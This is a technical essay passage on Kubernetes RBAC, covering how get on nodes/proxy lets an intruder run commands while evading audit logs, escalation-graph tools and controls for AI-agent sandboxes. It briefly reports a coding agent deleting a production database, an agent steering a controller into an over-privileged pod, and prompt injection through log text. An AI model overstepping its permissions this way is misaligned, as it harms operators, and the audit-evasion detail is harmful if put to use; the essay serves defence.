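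### What the audit log records

When a request to run a command passes through the API server, the audit log can record the full command and the account that sent it. If the intruder connects directly to the kubelet, the API server receives only the kubelet's permission check. In Helton's example, the log entry for this check lists the kubelet as the sender and includes neither the command nor the intruder's account.

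More detailed logging would add the account, because the check includes it, but not the command. The kubelet also caches the results of its checks, so several commands may leave only one log entry.

Elastic's *Kubernetes API Server Proxying Request to Kubelet* describes a detection rule that searches the audit log for requests to nodes/proxy. The rule can find requests that the API server forwarded, but not direct connections to the kubelet. To investigate direct connections, administrators need records of network traffic or of the processes that ran on the node.

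Aqua Security showed in 2022 that direct access to the kubelet avoids both auditing and admission control. Its test account had both *get* and *create* permissions, so the test could not reveal that *get* alone was enough to run commands.

### Sixty-nine charts

Helton searched published Helm charts and found 69 that mention *get* on nodes/proxy, including charts for widely used monitoring products from Datadog, Elastic and Grafana. His summary calls the charts "affected", but he explains that some grant the permission only when an administrator turns on an option. Cilium's chart, for example, grants it only when SPIRE, a system that issues identities to programs, is enabled.

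Others have described the finding more strongly. In *When “Read-Only” Isn’t*, Limanowski and Brown (2026) write that at least 69 charts "provision" the permission. Kubernetes refers to the default configurations of dozens of charts. This is plausible, but Helton did not publish a count of charts that grant the permission by default.

The 69 charts also represent fewer than 69 products, because eight are editions of vCluster, which creates virtual clusters inside a real one. Datadog's chart is on the list, although Helton credits the company with supporting the narrower permissions.

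A chart on the list creates this path only if someone installs it with the relevant options and its pods can reach a kubelet. An intruder would still have to take over one of those pods or steal its token. Helton did not count installations, so we cannot tell from the figure how many clusters were exposed.

It also leaves out roles that administrators write themselves. zwindler (2026) writes in *nodes/proxy GET* that people who use OpenTelemetry's operator to collect monitoring data probably have to write their own. He found this painful because the permissions needed depend on the type of collector and the data it receives, and he had to piece them together from several documents.

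### Flaw or intended behaviour

Helton reported the problem to the Kubernetes security team on 1 November 2025. On 23 January 2026 the team replied that the behaviour was intended and would not receive a CVE. He published his findings three days later.

The team agreed that nodes/proxy was risky but objected to the obvious fix, which was to make the kubelet and the API server require both *get* and *create* for running commands. The kubelet would need a special rule for the path that runs commands, and the API server would need to inspect the path of each request it forwards. The team called such logic "brittle, architecturally incorrect, and potentially incomplete". It preferred to give monitoring programs narrower permissions so that they could stop using nodes/proxy, and to consider later whether to deprecate the old method.

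Helton argues that authorization should depend on what an operation does, regardless of the protocol. His best evidence is that Kubernetes had already fixed the same problem in pods/exec, the usual permission for running commands in pods. Rory McCune, who blogs as raesene (2024), described the problem in *When Is Read Only Not Read Only*. A user with only *get* on pods/exec could not run commands with kubectl in version 1.29 but could in 1.31, after kubectl began using WebSocket by default. Kubernetes 1.35 added a second check for *create*, and its developers called the earlier result an "unexpected side effect" in a code comment.

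People had also disagreed about pods/exec. Red Hat's *Additional authorization to WebSocket stream* requested a second check because customers thought they would need the *create* permission, but it described the existing behaviour as expected.

The fix for pods/exec is only a partial precedent. That permission covers one operation, so the API server can always require *create*. nodes/proxy covers many operations, and the API server would have to interpret a path meant for the kubelet to know which one the client wants. The kubelet already reads the path to distinguish metrics, statistics and logs, as Helton points out, so a special rule there would be a smaller change. The security team's objection is therefore stronger for the API server than for the kubelet.

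Helton also argues that the two routes to the kubelet give inconsistent results, but his published tests don't establish this:

| Opening request | Direct to the kubelet | Through the API server |
|---|---|---|
| POST | refused | refused |
| GET, for WebSocket | command ran | no test shown |

In these tests, the result depended on the opening request rather than the route. The security team thought both programs would need a patch, which suggests that a WebSocket request might also succeed through the API server. If so, blocking the kubelet's port would not be a complete defence, although the audit log could record requests sent that way.

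Kubernetes has since added warnings to its documentation. The version 1.34 page listed how the kubelet chooses verbs and resources but had no warning beside the list. The current page warns that *get* on nodes/proxy is not read-only and authorizes commands in any container on the node. The project's list of risky permissions now includes the same warning. This should help people who write new roles, but anyone reviewing an old role still has to know that *get* has an unusual meaning for nodes/proxy.

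### Narrower permissions with a fallback

KEP-2862 introduced nodes/pods, nodes/healthz and nodes/configz, which cover reading the list of pods, the kubelet's health and its configuration. The feature first appeared in version 1.32 and has been on by default since 1.33, although Helton wrote that administrators had to enable it themselves. It became stable in version 1.36, in April 2026, and administrators can no longer turn it off.

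For these three kinds of request, the kubelet first checks the narrower permission. If the account lacks it, the kubelet checks nodes/proxy instead. Let *n*(*r*) be the narrower permission for request *r*. Account *u* may then make the request if

*u* holds *n*(*r*), or *u* holds nodes/proxy.

Requests to run commands have no narrower permission, so only the second condition applies. The effect on a few accounts, each with the verb *get*, is as follows:

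| Permissions held | List pods | Read health | Run commands over WebSocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| nodes/pods | yes | no | no |
| nodes/pods and nodes/healthz | yes | yes | no |
| nodes/proxy | yes | yes | yes |
| nodes/pods and nodes/proxy | yes | yes | yes |

Upgrading to version 1.36 therefore doesn't reduce any account's reachable authority. Adding nodes/pods to a role doesn't reduce it either, unless an administrator also removes nodes/proxy. The Kubernetes project kept the fallback so that programs with the old permission would still work after an upgrade.

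Clusters with nodes on different versions are another reason to keep nodes/proxy for a while. An old kubelet accepts only nodes/proxy for listing pods, so a program with only nodes/pods couldn't list the pods on that node. Vendors that support old clusters have to choose permissions by version or let administrators choose. A May 2026 change to Sysdig's security agent does both (GitHub, 2026). The agent no longer receives nodes/proxy by default. If an administrator turns on live logs, it receives nodes/log on version 1.36 or later and nodes/proxy on older versions.

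Other projects have also reduced their use of the permission. Rook, which manages storage, removed it in version 1.19.1, and OpenTelemetry's charts made it conditional, according to zwindler.

The new permissions don't cover every legitimate use. According to the documentation's list of paths, nodes/log covers only the node's own logs, so a program that reads containers' logs from the kubelet still needs nodes/proxy. It could instead request the logs through the API server with the pods/log permission.

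The proposal leaves running commands and attaching to processes under nodes/proxy, on the grounds that an intruder who can do one gains little from the other. This is a good reason to keep the two operations together, but it doesn't explain why they should share a permission with reading logs.

KEP-2862 also doesn't limit a program to the kubelet on its own node. If a DaemonSet's service account has cluster-wide nodes/pods permission, an intruder who steals one token can list the pods on every node they can reach. Listing pods is far less dangerous than running commands, but it can help the intruder choose a target.

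### One missing edge

A graph tool that looked only for *create* would have missed Helton's path. Suppose a cluster has 40 nodes, a monitoring DaemonSet with *get* on nodes/proxy, and one operator that holds *cluster-admin* and runs in a single pod. The DaemonSet's pods can reach every kubelet, and the only other escalation edges are the tokens on each node.

An intruder who captures any node finds the DaemonSet's token there. They can use it to run a command in the operator's pod, read the operator's token and become a cluster admin. The tool's result depends on its rule for nodes/proxy:

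| Verb that the rule requires | Nodes with a path to cluster admin in the graph |
|---|---|
| *create* | 1 |
| *get* or *create* | 40 |

With the *create* rule, the graph contains only the path from the operator's own node. An administrator might respond by putting the operator on its own well-protected node, but an intruder on any of the other 39 nodes could still reach it.

More passes of the calculation cannot correct the error. Suppose the tool replaces *Y*(*S*) in the formula for reachable authority with *Y*′(*S*), the identities that its own rules find. If the rules miss some edges but add no false ones, *Y*′(*S*) is always a subset of *Y*(*S*). Both calculations start with the same identity, so after each pass the tool's set *S*′ₖ is contained in the true set *S*ₖ:

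*S*′ₖ₊₁ = *S*′ₖ ∪ *Y*′(*S*′ₖ) ⊆ *S*ₖ ∪ *Y*(*S*ₖ) = *S*ₖ₊₁.

The tool can therefore reach a stable result that is too small, with no sign that anything is missing.

A rule that accepts *get* can cause the opposite error. If a firewall stops the DaemonSet's pods from reaching other nodes' kubelets, the graph may still show all 40 paths, though the direct attack would fail from 39 of the nodes. To avoid this, a tool would have to make network access a condition of the edge.

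### Which tools include the path

KubeHound has no edge for nodes/proxy with either verb. The newest release that DEV.co listed in July 2026 came out before Helton's disclosure, and some delay is likely because KubeHound, as Datadog Security Labs describes it, collects attacks from existing research. But Aqua published its nodes/proxy attack in 2022, before KubeHound's first release, so KubeHound was already missing a published nodes/proxy attack before Helton's finding.

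Some tools that check permissions against a list had already covered *get*. By October 2025, RBAC Atlas, a public catalogue of risky permissions, included the verb in a critical rule called *Node proxy access (Kubelet API)*. Within two days of Helton's post, the catalogue had a separate rule, *Node proxy GET RCE via WebSocket*, that explains how *get* can be used to run commands. An administrator who followed the earlier rule would have investigated the right roles even without knowing about WebSocket.

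Other rules were narrower. In April 2025, Prowler, a cloud security scanner, documented a rule that flags *create* on nodes/proxy or pods/exec. Palo Alto Networks still described the same rule in its Cortex documentation in August 2026. As described, the rule would not flag a role with only *get*, although another rule in the same product might.

The status of rbac-police is less clear. It checks for nodes/proxy, but according to RepositoryStats' *PaloAltoNetworks / rbac-police*, the project had gone about two years without a change by December 2024. Unless development has resumed, its check still uses whatever verbs its developers chose in 2022.

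A tool can avoid the problem by ignoring the verb. ARMO's *C-0279* describes a Kubescape check for any access to nodes/proxy, although its list of accounts with default access mentions only *create*. Kyverno publishes an admission policy that looks for nodes/proxy in any ClusterRole, whatever the verb. As published, the policy only reports these roles, and an administrator has to change a setting to block them. Ignoring the verb also flags roles that programs need, but those roles still deserve a review.

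In February 2026, Limanowski and Brown announced that NodeZero, a commercial testing product from Horizon3.ai, tries the attack in the customer's cluster. A successful test confirms both the permission and the network connection, which a search of roles cannot do. But the test covers only the credentials and kubelets it can reach, so a failure from one pod doesn't rule out success from another.

Administrators can test their RBAC auditing and graphing tools by creating a service account in a trial cluster with only *get* on nodes/proxy. A tool that reports nothing for that account, or shows no edge from it to the pods, would also miss a monitoring program with the same role.

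## AI agents and their sandboxes in a cluster

An AI agent's requests are less predictable than a monitoring program's, because a language model chooses the agent's next action and may write new code to carry it out. Many teams run that code in a sandbox, which separates it from their other programs. When the sandbox is a pod, RBAC limits the API requests that the code inside it and the controller that creates it can make. RBAC also limits operations agents, which diagnose or repair the cluster through the API server.

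### What each one needs

Code that fixes a bug or analyses a spreadsheet rarely needs anything from the API server. Its pod always has a service account, but the account needs no roles and the pod needs no token. The controller needs a token because it creates and deletes pods.

| | Service account | Token | Network routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a sandbox | one without roles | none | only the hosts its task requires |
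| Controller | its own, with control of pods in the sandboxes' namespace | short-lived | the API server |
| Operations agent | its own, with a role for its task | short-lived | the API server and the language model |

This assumes the program that calls the language model runs outside the sandbox. If it runs inside, the sandbox also needs network access to the model and a key for it, and any code the agent writes could read that key.

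A strong barrier around a container makes it harder to escape to the node, but it doesn't make a token inside the container any less useful. Code that never leaves its sandbox can still send requests to the API server if it has a token and a network route.

### Agent Sandbox

Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* documents a project that adds a Sandbox custom resource to the API. Each Sandbox object describes one pod with a stable name and optional storage that survives restarts. A controller creates the pod and can pause, resume or delete it. An agent often needs a single machine that keeps its files between tasks, whereas Deployments suit interchangeable copies of a program.

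The project relies on other software to isolate the container from its node. An administrator can choose gVisor, which handles a program's system calls instead of letting them go straight to the node's kernel, or Kata Containers, which runs the pod in a small virtual machine. The minimal example in the documentation sets only a name and an image, so it doesn't request gVisor or Kata Containers or turn off the service account token. Unless the controller or the cluster fills in those settings, the pod gets ordinary container isolation and a token for the *default* service account. An administrator can check this by creating a test sandbox and reading its pod's settings.

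Network access is also a separate decision. Kubernetes' *Composing Sandbox with Network Policies* calls the Sandbox a low-level building block and combines it with a network policy that limits its connections. Administrators can also put network rules in a SandboxTemplate, a reusable configuration described in Google Cloud's *Agent Sandbox CRDs*. Either way, the cluster needs a network add-on to enforce the rules. Kubernetes' example for Microsoft's AKS warns that clusters without one silently ignore the policy. The policy object would look correct even though the sandbox could still connect to anything, so the only reliable check is to try a forbidden connection.

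Software built on Agent Sandbox can set stricter defaults. kagent, a system for running AI agents on Kubernetes, has a controller that creates Sandbox objects. According to *Agent Sandbox*, kagent's sandboxes can open outbound connections only to domains on an allowlist and can write files only in their working directory and /tmp.

### The optional admission policy

Administrators can install a policy that makes the API server reject unsafe Sandbox objects. According to Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)*, a Sandbox must use gVisor and turn off automatic token mounting. It can't add a token through a projected volume, mount the node's directories, or run a privileged container. The rules also cover init containers, which run before the main one, so nobody can hide a privileged container there. The project tests the policy with one acceptable Sandbox and 17 that each break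 a rule.

The policy leaves some gaps:

- It checks Sandbox objects, so an identity that can create pods directly can avoid it. Pod Security admission would still apply to those pods.
- Neither the rules nor the tests mention ordinary secret volumes. If a secret in the namespace holds a permanent token, someone who can create Sandboxes may be able to mount it.
- It doesn't limit outbound connections over the pod's own network.

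An example of the last gap is the cloud metadata server, a local address from which a cloud machine can get information about itself and sometimes credentials. According to the policy's documentation, a ban on using the node's network effectively blocks this address. But Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* recommends a network policy to block it where pods can use Google Cloud identities, so administrators shouldn't rely on the ban alone.

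The policy also requires settings specific to Google's GKE. Administrators on another provider, or those who use Kata Containers, would have to edit it.

Without this policy, permission to create Sandboxes is an escalation edge much like permission to create pods. In a Kubernetes example, a Sandbox specifies a service account and its pod receives that account's token. Someone who can create Sandboxes in a namespace could therefore specify a more powerful account from the same namespace. KubeHound's edge for pod creation would miss this because the role lists Sandboxes, not pods.

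Letting users create SandboxClaims is safer. A claim takes a ready-made sandbox from a pool, and the pool's template determines the pod's settings. As long as users can't change the template, they shouldn't be able to choose the service account.

### Inspect's Kubernetes sandbox

Inspect is open-source software from the UK's AI Security Institute for testing AI models. Some tests give an agent a task and a machine to work on, and a plugin runs those machines as pods. The institute designed the plugin around its own infrastructure and expects that other organisations may need to adapt it.

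UK AISI distinguishes three types of isolation. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation prevents the model from taking over the host machine, and network isolation controls its connections to other systems. An administrator can stop a sandbox from using the Kubernetes API by removing its token or by closing the route to the API server. Doing both is safer, because a single mistake then won't give the sandbox a usable identity.

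METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, runs Inspect tests in a system called Hawk. At Hawk's standard isolation level, a task's configuration must specify any internet access, either to named hosts or to the whole internet. According to METR, even a task with access to the whole internet cannot reach other pods, the nodes or the Kubernetes API. At a stricter level, the configuration must name each host exactly. A test's author can also keep one part of the test, such as the hidden answers, off the network.

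Hawk treats the runner, the program that conducts the test, as trusted. METR explains that the runner makes all calls to the model, using a short-lived credential belonging to the person who started the test. The model provider's key is stored elsewhere. No file in the agent's sandbox contains a credential for the model.

Some trusted program still has to start the pods, so it needs the permissions of a controller. Installing the plugin does not automatically install METR's network rules. Another team that uses it should check what its own sandboxes can reach, which runtime they use, and whether they contain a token.

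### A controller and a deployment account

Suppose a research company runs its agents' code in a namespace called *trials*. The cluster has five service accounts:

| Service account | Namespace | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| *sandbox* | *trials* | nothing beyond the defaults |
| *launcher* | *control* | create pods in *trials* |
| *deployer* | *trials* | create deployments in every namespace |
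| *archive* | *storage* | read secrets in *storage* |
| *platform* | *system-tools* | everything, through *cluster-admin* |

The sandboxes run under *sandbox* and have no token. *Launcher* belongs to the controller, and *deployer* belongs to a tool that installs the company's programs. Every namespace enforces the *restricted* level, and no secret contains a token. This section does not consider container escapes yet.

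Code in a sandbox has no service account it can use, so if it can reach the API server, it can send only anonymous requests. If someone left token mounting on, the code could act as the *sandbox* service account, which would give it almost no additional permissions.

An intruder who controls *launcher* can do far more, because a pod's creator chooses its service account:

*S*₀ = {*launcher*}

*S*₁ = {*launcher*, *sandbox*, *deployer*}

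*S*₂ = {*launcher*, *sandbox*, *deployer*, *archive*, *platform*}

A third pass adds nothing. The controller was supposed to create sandboxes in one namespace, but it can become a cluster admin in two steps.

The administrators decide to move *deployer* to a namespace called *release*, where *launcher* can't create pods. A service account can't change namespace, so they create a new *deployer* in *release*, give it the same permissions, and switch the deployment tool to it. They must then delete the old account or its bindings, because *launcher* could otherwise keep using it. After the move, the calculation from *launcher* ends at {*launcher*, *sandbox*}.

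| Starting point | *deployer* in *trials* | *deployer* in *release* |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed code without a token | no service account | no service account |
| Sandboxed code with a token | *sandbox* | *sandbox* |
| *launcher* | all five | *launcher*, *sandbox* |

The move protects the rest of the cluster if someone takes over the controller, but it changes nothing for code confined to its sandbox. The company doesn't have to remove any permission from *deployer* or *launcher*.

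This protection depends on *trials* enforcing the *restricted* level. If the namespace allowed privileged pods, *launcher* could create one on the node where the deployment tool runs and read the new *deployer*'s token there. It would then reach all five accounts again.

A container escape would have the same effect if a sandbox shared a node with the deployment tool. The company could reserve some nodes for sandboxes, but every DaemonSet running on those nodes would still leave a token there.

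Agent Sandbox installs its controller in its own namespace, and the controller can manage Sandboxes in many others. A controller that serves every namespace needs permission to create pods in all of them. If *launcher* had that permission, it could run a pod as *deployer* in *release* or go straight to *platform*, so moving *deployer* would not help.

An agent may be able to misuse the controller without taking it over. One goal of the Agent Sandbox project is to let agents use its API themselves, for example to request another sandbox. If the company's controller accepted such requests and let the agent choose the service account, the agent could ask for a pod that runs as *deployer*. As with the database operator in the bookshop, the agent's authority includes whatever it can make the controller do. The controller should therefore set the service account itself and accept only harmless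 settings from the agent, such as the amount of memory.

### Operations agents

An operations agent needs API access. KubeFM's *AI Agents Need Audit Trails* is a September 2026 interview with John McBride, whose company, Paper Compute, builds gateways and monitoring systems for agents. McBride thinks RBAC already suits these agents well. He would give them broad read access to diagnose problems and let them add copies of a busy program. With testing around them, repairs such as rolling back a faulty release could follow soon. He would not let an agent spend hundreds or thousands of dollars on new machines.

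This order is sensible, but the permissions don't match the tasks exactly:

| Task | Permission | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs and settings | the built-in *view* role | reading any password that a program has logged |
| Read everything in the cluster | *get* and *list* on all resources | reading every secret, and running commands through nodes/proxy |
| Add copies of a program | *update* on deployments/scale | reducing the program to zero copies |
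| Roll back a release | *update* on deployments | running a pod under any service account in the namespace |

"Broad read access" could describe either of the first two rows. The *view* role excludes secrets and nodes/proxy, but *get* on every resource includes both. An administrator who chose the wider rule to save time could let a diagnostic agent control the cluster.

RBAC can't allow an agent to add replicas but forbid it to remove them, because the number of replicas is in the contents of the request, which RBAC doesn't check. An admission policy can reject a request that sets the number too low. It could also let an agent change a deployment's image but not its service account.

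McBride also suggests letting an agent try a repair in a test cluster first. The agent then needs no permission to change the real cluster if a person or another program applies the repair. But if a deployment tool with wide permissions applies whatever the agent writes, the agent can still use the tool's authority, so someone has to review the change or the tool has to restrict what it accepts.

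Many operations agents answer questions for engineers who have different permissions. Constrained impersonation suits these agents because it can let an agent impersonate an engineer only to list pods, so the agent can show her just the pods she may see.

### The LiteLLM compromises

The best-documented incident involving agent software began on 24 March 2026, when attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. LiteLLM lets programs use language models from many providers, and some agent frameworks install it automatically. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes, though a download doesn't mean that the code ran in a cluster.

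FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, describes it in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). A code editor plugin had installed the package on one of the company's machines, and a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. FutureSearch found that the malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and Kubernetes settings and sent them to the attackers.

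The malware also looked for a service account token. If it found one, it read the secrets in every namespace and tried to create a privileged pod on every node to install a backdoor there. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) confirms that the malware could create privileged pods if it had a usable token. LiteLLM's statement confirms the search for Kubernetes tokens but doesn't mention the pods. None of the three sources names a cluster in which the pods started.

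How far the malware could get depended on the affected program's service account:

| Service account | Secrets | Privileged pods |
|---|---|---|
| Only the default permissions | refused | refused |
| May read secrets across the cluster | stolen | refused, unless a stolen token allows them |
| Holds *cluster-admin* | stolen | created, unless admission control rejects them |

The malware created its pods in kube-system. Administrators often can't enforce a strict Pod Security level there, because some of Kubernetes' own components need privileged access. RBAC was therefore the more dependable defence. A program that only passes requests to language models has no reason to call the API server, so its pod could have run without a service account token. The malware could still have stolen any passwords and model keys in the container, unless network rules blocked the upload. It sent the data to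 models.litellm.cloud, which isn't a LiteLLM domain, so a list of permitted hosts would probably have excluded that address.

The attack also involved security scanners. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the LiteLLM releases to a token exposed through Trivy, which the attackers had compromised on 19 March. Datadog Security Labs found that the attackers also compromised software that runs KICS automatically. Krieger and colleagues had tested KICS alongside Trivy. On 22 March, the attackers' server hosted a script that used a DaemonSet to install a backdoor on every node of a Kubernetes cluster, or to erase the nodes if they appeared to be in Iran.

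Datadog Security Labs recommends checking whether the LiteLLM malware got into a cluster by searching the audit log for unusual reads of secrets and for pods whose names contain "node-setup". Trend Micro recommends looking for the same pods in kube-system. Removing the package isn't enough, because the attackers may already have copied credentials or installed the backdoor.

LiteLLM was compromised again in October, this time through a platform for running agents. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describe an experimental system whose agents proposed code changes on GitHub. The system's GitHub token belonged to an owner of the whole organisation. In May, someone accidentally published the platform's master key, and the company hid it but didn't revoke it. An attacker used the key 136 days later, took the owner's token, and gained control of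 all the company's repositories.

The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers. LiteLLM had temporarily allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release, so the attacker used one token to start a malicious release and the other to approve it. With the owner's token, the attacker could have removed the approval rule instead, but Jensen and Wang think the attacker used separate tokens to attract less attention.

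Jensen and Wang describe no Kubernetes step in this chain, but the platform had the same problem as *launcher* before the move. It did one modest job with a credential that also gave access to everything else. A token that could only propose changes in a few repositories would have given the attacker much less access.

### New controls or ordinary least privilege

Both LiteLLM attacks relied on stolen credentials, and neither depended on an agent choosing to do something harmful. The March malware ran as ordinary code inside the affected program, so better control of an agent's decisions would not have stopped it. Both attacks support the older advice to give each program only the permissions it needs.

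Others argue that agents need something more. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* claims that agents break Kubernetes' security assumptions because their dependencies change as they work and they use credentials for several systems. Yet several of its remedies are familiar, including a separate job for each task and short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials. In *The Untrusted Tenant*, kenhuangus accepts that agents are still applications but considers their behaviour inherently unpredictable. His example is a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database with no attacker involved.

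ARMO argues that existing controls limit a pod but not what an agent does within those limits. It calls for tools that watch which APIs an agent calls and which processes it starts, and block behaviour that looks wrong. ARMO sells security software, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But it is right that RBAC doesn't distinguish a useful deletion from a harmful one if the agent has permission to delete the object.

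Reachable authority is the most that anyone could do with a program's identity, whether the cause is an intruder, a bug or a bad decision by a language model. The calculation doesn't assume that the program behaves predictably, so replacing an ordinary program with an agent under the same service account leaves its reachable authority unchanged. The replacement may change how likely something is to use the dangerous parts of that authority.

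An agent may also read text that strangers wrote, such as a URL in a server log, and a language model can wrongly treat such text as instructions. A stranger could then influence the agent without access to the cluster. RBAC can't prevent this, but it limits the damage to what the agent's identity can reach.

Ordinary controls are enough to keep sandboxed code away from the Kubernetes API, because the code needs neither a token for the API nor a route to it. A controller has a fixed job, so administrators can limit it by giving it a narrow role and placing other accounts carefully. The case for new controls is strongest for operations agents, because the permissions that make them useful are often dangerous. For example, an agent allowed to roll back any release in *shop* can break the bookshop without following any escalation edge.

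Such an agent needs checks on individual actions, for example an admission policy, a limit on how many objects it may change in an hour, or human approval. InfoQ proposes four phases of trust, starting with shadow mode, in which an agent typically suggests actions without carrying them out. Administrators could use that phase to see which permissions the agent would need, write the narrowest role that covers them, and calculate what that role can reach before letting the agent act.
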